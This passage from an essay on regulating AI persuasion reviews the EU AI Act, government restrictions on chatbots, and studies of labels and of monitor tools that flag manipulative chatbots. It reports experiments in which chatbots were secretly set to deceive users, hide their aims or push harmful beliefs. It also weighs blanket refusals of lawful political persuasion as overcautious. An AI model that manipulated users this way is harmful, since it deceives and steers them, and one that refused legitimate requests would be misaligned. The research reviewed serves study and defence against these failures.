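An honest chatbot that talks the voter out of her views on tax doesn't satisfy the second element, no matter how many other voters it talks to. A chatbot that invents its figures uses a deceptive technique, and might well change how she votes. The regulator would still have to prove significant harm, which is difficult when the result is one vote for a legal party. Its case might be stronger if it pointed to a large group of voters, but it would then be arguing that the outcome of an election was harmful, which a regulator appointed by one of the parties should be very reluctant to do.

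The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say that lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. They describe persuasion as open about its aims and respectful of autonomy. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it gives people relevant and accurate information and helps them evaluate it. The guidelines also say that a system can be manipulative even if nobody intended it to be, for example because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data. The guidelines aren't binding, and the European Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

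The guidelines answer much of the complaint that Europe has outlawed changing people's minds, but they leave some uncertainty about one-sided arguments. The chatbot that told Nadia only the good points of a vaccine gave her accurate information but did little to help her evaluate it. Its answer doesn't quite fit the Commission's description of lawful persuasion or clearly meet the definition of the banned kind. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to make its chatbot give both sides of everything, or avoid politics, although the Act requires neither. This is a prediction based on the size of the fines, and a regulator could make such caution less likely by publishing examples of one-sided advocacy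 that it considers legal.

### Governments that restrict chatbots anyway

Some governments already use safety as a reason to control political speech by AI. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, of the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, calls this "Censorship Masked As Safety". His essay *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (2026), published by The Conversation, draws on two reports, from 2025 and 2026, in which he and his colleagues examined how 12 countries and regions regulate AI.

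They found that governments often control what AI says through older rules, such as laws on national security or propaganda against the state, instead of new AI laws. This supports the critic's distrust of officials but weakens the claim that warnings about AI persuasion are to blame, because a government that can already prosecute people for insulting it doesn't need those warnings to restrict what chatbots say. Calvet-Bademunt himself accepts that AI can do real harm and that governments should deal with it.

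China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to the process that critics fear. They require content to uphold "core socialist values", and they demand a security assessment for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise society. The rules thus treat the power to persuade as a risk that triggers a legal duty. But China censored political speech long before it had chatbots, so the rules gave officials a new way to do what they already wanted to do.

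A case from India may show how a warning about AI can lead to restrictions on speech. In February 2024 a minister said that Google's Gemini had broken Indian law in answering a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. A week later the technology ministry told platforms to make sure their AI did not threaten the integrity of elections, and to get government permission before releasing unreliable models. It withdrew the demand for permission within about two weeks. Meanwhile Google said it was limiting Gemini's answers about the Indian election out of caution. The worry about AI and elections, the official pressure and the loss of lawful answers all came within a month. But Google had already announced similar limits for the American election, so the ministry may have had little to do with its decision.

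### What a record of abuse proves

A government that invokes AI persuasion to silence its critics gives us no evidence about how persuasive AI is. Similarly, if a mayor uses the fire regulations to close his opponent's campaign office, he has abused his power, but the office may still be a fire hazard. People would have good reason to want a second inspector and a quick appeal, but not to doubt that fire is a danger.

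Because warnings can be abused to justify restrictions, a warning from someone who gains from the restriction can deserve less trust than one from an independent expert. In an earlier article, Calvet-Bademunt complained of a "fear-driven narrative" about AI in elections and quoted Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, who compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb. He contrasted this with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's analysis of 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, half of which weren't deceptive. Jourová's comparison looks badly exaggerated for that year. Barnes's warning about a trusted assistant was a different prediction about a different technology, so Jourová's mistake does little to refute it.

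A record of abuse matters much more when someone is drafting a rule, because the drafter has to consider who will enforce it and what they stand to gain. Weaver's strongest complaint about AB 2655 is that it let candidates and serving politicians seek court orders against material about themselves. Even an honest politician would find it hard to judge whether a video that was losing her votes was deceptive. Arizona's law, which the National Law Review's article describes as preferable, leaves less room for abuse. It requires creators of deceptive deepfakes of candidates to disclose that they used AI, exempts satire, and fines offenders $10 a day at first. An official who misused it could cause a satirist some trouble and get him a small fine, but could not have his video taken down in the week before a vote.

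## Protective measures and how far each overrides the listener

Many ways of protecting people from AI persuasion don't require a court. A company can test a model before releasing it, a chatbot can show who pays for it, and a second AI can warn users when the chatbot plays on their fears. Proponents of the paternalism critique have much more reason to object to some of these measures than to others, and four questions help identify which. Can the listener decline the measure? Does it add information or remove it? Does it respond to how the chatbot persuades (the process) or to what it argues for (the conclusion)? Whose good does it serve?

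The table ranks six measures, in their usual forms, from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | Can she decline it? | Effect on information | Process or conclusion? | Whose good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | No, but testing alone asks nothing of her | None until the company acts on the results | Process, if the tests look for tactics | Users and the public |
| Disclosing the AI and who pays for it | She can ignore it | Adds | Process | Mainly hers |
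| Flagging tactics during a conversation | Yes, if she can switch it off | Adds | Process, if the flags are accurate | Mainly hers |
| Showing opposing arguments by default | Yes, if she can switch it off | Adds | Mostly process, though somebody must choose the arguments | Hers and public debate's |
| Refusing to produce certain persuasion | Only by going elsewhere | Removes | Either | Hers, other people's or the company's |
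| Banning it | No | Removes | Either | Often several groups' |

The order of these measures is only a guide, because a warning that covered the screen every minute would be more intrusive than a ban on chatbots that pretend to be nurses. A measure clearly overrides the listener if it keeps her from an argument she wants to hear because somebody dislikes the conclusion. It protects her autonomy if it leaves the conclusion to her and either tells her something useful about the speaker or removes a lie she couldn't have checked. The hard cases are in between, such as a warning so alarming that she stops listening to good arguments.

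### Testing and labels

Testing affects listeners only through what the company does with the results. Listeners lose nothing of value if the company trains a model to stop inventing statistics. But if it also trains the model not to argue for lower taxes, they lose arguments the model could have given them, and they may never know it.

Labels are easier to study. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of label a few days before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Some saw no label, some a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and some both the notice and the chatbot's instructions. The instructions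 told the chatbot which side to argue for, to persuade with facts and evidence, and to hide its goal.

The chatbot moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with the AI label. The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to a chatbot anyway. When people also saw the instructions, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

Labeling written messages as AI-generated doesn't seem to make them much less persuasive either, even when readers couldn't otherwise tell who wrote them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message about a policy in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average, with no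 significant difference between the three groups. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that some earlier studies found people thought less of messages with an AI label. But in one of the clearest examples, people rated how persuasive the arguments were, which is a poor guide to whether they changed their minds.

A label can succeed without reducing persuasion, because it still informs readers that a machine wrote the argument, which they may want to know. It fails only if its purpose was to make them resist the argument. As McKenna would point out, a sound argument for importing cheaper medicines is just as sound when a machine wrote it, and a critic of paternalism could reasonably ask why a government should want readers to resist it.

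The disclosure of instructions is harder to assess. People learned that the chatbot had been instructed to promote one side and to conceal this, which is a good reason to discount a one-sided case. They didn't learn which claims were false, so they may have discounted the true ones as well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's aim from the effect of learning that it had been told to hide that aim. If the concealment put people off, rather than the aim, a campaign that was open from the start might lose much less influence.

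Disclosing a commercial interest had less effect in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026). They let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue, after randomly designating a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote those books. When the researchers labelled the books "Sponsored" and warned people that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5% still chose one, and the drop from 61.2% could be due to chance.

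These readers may have had little reason to resist. Someone choosing between novels she might enjoy equally loses little by letting the seller decide, like the shoppers in Mercier's toothpaste example. Most people who had chosen to keep their book over a dollar in cash still kept it after learning which books the chatbot had promoted. The result is more worrying for pensions or medical treatments, where a poor choice does more harm, but people might also take a label more seriously when making those choices.

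### Warnings during the conversation

A label shown at the start of a conversation can't cover what the chatbot does later. In *LLM Wardens* (May 2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues tested a second AI, called a warden, that reads the conversation and privately advises the user. The warden can't block or change what the chatbot writes, and the user can ignore its advice.

In one experiment, 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as which job candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee. People made the choice the dishonest adviser wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden, a second AI model meant to protect them, and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser, so protecting people might not require the most advanced AI.

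The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers. When the adviser had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In one hiring conversation, the user expressed a preference for a candidate and an honest adviser then raised doubts about that candidate. The warden warned the user about this, although a good adviser should sometimes raise such doubts.

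Whether such a warden helps overall depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations involve a dishonest adviser. At the rates in the experiment, the warden would prevent about 18 bad choices (50 × 0.35) and spoil about 82 good ones (950 × 0.086). If the two kinds of mistake matter equally, it does more good than harm only when the share of dishonest conversations, *s*, is large enough that:

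0.35 × *s* > 0.086 × (1 − *s*), or *s* > about 20%

The figures come from a small study, so the threshold is rough. Some mistakes may also matter less than others. When the warden made people wary of giving an honest coding assistant access to a folder, they usually offered to share particular files instead, which was little trouble. Still, the calculation suggests that a warden makes more sense on a site known for scams than on every chatbot a person uses.

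*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger effect from DISARM, an interface that names manipulative tactics. In the study, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot secretly set up to steer them towards a harmful belief, for example by encouraging risky decisions about money. About half used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted them with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put small tags under manipulative replies, which users could click to see the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic and the chatbot's hidden aim. People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with it moved 3.3.

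Users had to see the first notice but could ignore the rest, much like the soft paternalist's approach at Mill's damaged bridge. Every participant was talking to a manipulative chatbot, so the warnings were deserved, unlike those about honest advisers in the warden study. Smith and colleagues did not test the interface with an honest chatbot, so nobody knows how much good advice it would lead people to reject.

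The flags also relied on information that would rarely be available in ordinary use. The chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply, and the interface read that plan. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would be unlikely to share its chatbot's plans with a warning system, so the flags would have to be based on the text alone. When the researchers tried to identify tactics that way, two of them agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more than chance (a score of at most 0.106). Similar judgements divided the raters of Gemini's messages, and an unreliable flag can mislead the listener as much as the chatbot does.

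*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that reads only the conversation. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that slipped in tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. Without warnings, people followed its manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. Warnings at the moment a tactic appeared reduced this to 53.7%. Making people write a response to each warning had no clear further benefit, and briefing them about the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they complied.

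Even so, 80% of participants never marked any manipulative message as manipulative, and people who saw the successful warnings reported no greater awareness than anyone else. They may have become warier without becoming better at recognising manipulation. That wariness is still useful if the chatbot is dishonest, but it protects autonomy less than the designers of such warnings might hope.

### Doubting what is true

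Research on misinformation suggests that measures meant to make people warier of false claims can also make them doubt true ones. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) report experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw realistic social media posts containing a fact-check, tips for spotting false news or news coverage of misinformation, and then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, nearly all these measures reduced belief in the true claims as well as the false ones.

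The researchers had designed gentler versions, such as tips that concentrated on spotting bias instead of fakes, and these did hardly any better. In Hong Kong, none of the measures had a statistically significant effect. In the United States, both the good and the bad effects had disappeared a week later. Most of the measures had no effect on people's trust in institutions. (Hoes and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2024) adds Facebook's parent company, Meta, to the declared interests as a funder, along with one author's commercial affiliation.)

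Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment exactly, but the review *From emergence to amplification* describes similar findings by two other teams. One of them observed that warning people who had not encountered any misinformation may do more harm than good. The review also cites two more teams that found no risk of such measures backfiring.

The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* accepts that any measure may create some general scepticism about the news, but suggests that study design may be partly responsible. If a study shows people more false items than true ones, for example, they may learn to doubt everything. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, found that teaching people about manipulative techniques in advance helped them tell true from false without making them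 distrustful in general. It is less clear whether that training helps outside a test. A 2025 study by Wang, Phillips and colleagues is titled *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*.

A measure can make people better at telling true from false and still leave them wrong more often. Suppose a woman reads 100 news stories, of which 90 are true. She believes 80% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones, so she judges 72 + 5 = 77 stories correctly. After a campaign against misinformation, she believes 70% of the true stories and only 20% of the false ones. The gap between her belief in true and false stories has grown from 30 percentage points to 50, but she now judges only 63 + 8 = 71 stories correctly, because she rejects nine more true stories and only three more false ones.

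Some mistakes matter more than others, so the campaign could still be worthwhile if one of the three was a belief that bleach cures an infection. But *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found that people already tend to err on the side of doubt, which counts against a measure that makes them more doubtful.

This gives proponents of the critique an objection to such a measure that doesn't rely on rights or the danger of censorship. Its supporters say they want to help people judge for themselves, but if it leads people to reject good evidence along with bad, it damages that ability. A chatbot can no longer sway a voter who dismisses every figure it gives, but she isn't judging its arguments either. A fair test of any warning therefore has to include honest chatbots and true claims, as the warden study did.

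### Opposing arguments, refusals and bans

Showing opposing arguments by default avoids some of this problem, because it gives the listener something to weigh instead of a general reason for doubt. It also deals with selective evidence, which most warnings about tactics would miss. Few people ask for the other side. In the DISARM experiment, only 5.5% of users' messages asked for a balanced view or an alternative, even though the interface had displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative.

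Somebody still has to choose the opposing arguments and decide how much space they get. A company could summarise each large party's main arguments on tax and let users switch the summary off. But the same policy applied to climate change could let a misleading petition cancel out the effect of telling people about the scientific consensus, as in the experiment that Mitchell and Douglas describe. A default meant to help people judge could then make them less likely to believe something true. A button that offers the other side would also suit the student who asked about inheritance tax better than a paragraph that always appears.

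The paternalism critique applies more strongly when an assistant refuses a listener than when it refuses someone trying to deceive listeners. If a campaigner asks for a thousand letters from invented nurses and the assistant refuses, it is responding to a deceptive process, and readers lose nothing they would have wanted. If a voter asks for the case for lower taxes and the assistant refuses, it turns away the listener herself. That refusal responds to the subject, or perhaps to the conclusion, and may protect the company from controversy more than it protects her.

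A legal ban differs from an assistant's refusal mainly in that the listener can't avoid it by switching to another assistant. However good the legislator's intentions, the paternalism critique is much stronger against a ban on arguing for a particular policy than against a ban on invented evidence, because only the first keeps her from hearing honest arguments.

### The same conversation under a warning and a refusal

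Suppose the voter in the tax example opens a campaign's chatbot that argues for tax cuts. It gives her 20 true facts about growth and public revenue, one invented figure, and an unfounded claim that most of her neighbours have already changed their minds.

With an optional warning, the listener has switched on a warden. It flags that the chatbot argues for only one side, that the warden found no source for one figure, and that the remark about her neighbours pressures her without giving her a reason. She asked for this warning, which serves her own good, and she can read it, ignore it or turn the warden off. It gives her more information and takes none away. The warden responds to how the chatbot argued, so it would flag the same things in a chatbot that argued for higher taxes.

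In a refusal, the chatbot's provider blocks political persuasion, so the chatbot tells her that it can't discuss the case for tax cuts. She can't opt out of the block, though she can look for another chatbot. She avoids the invented figure and the pressure but also loses the 20 true facts. The provider blocks the subject before the chatbot has done anything wrong, so it would block an entirely honest conversation too. It may be acting for her good, for the sake of the election or to keep out of the news, and she can't tell which.

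The warning does better on all four questions, but it could still leave the voter judging worse than she would have without it, if the warden is wrong about the figure or makes her so suspicious that she dismisses the 20 true facts. It also can't help people who don't use it. A lonely man who has trusted his AI companion for two years may well turn off a program that labels the companion manipulative, even though he may need the warning more than the voter does. His choice can also affect other people, as refusing a vaccine does.

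A narrower refusal would meet much of this concern. The provider could stop its chatbot from inventing figures or making up what the neighbours think, while still letting it argue for tax cuts. Nobody could switch that protection off, but neither the voter nor the lonely man would lose an argument they wanted to hear. The warden could then focus on the remaining one-sidedness, and each of them could decide whether to listen to it.
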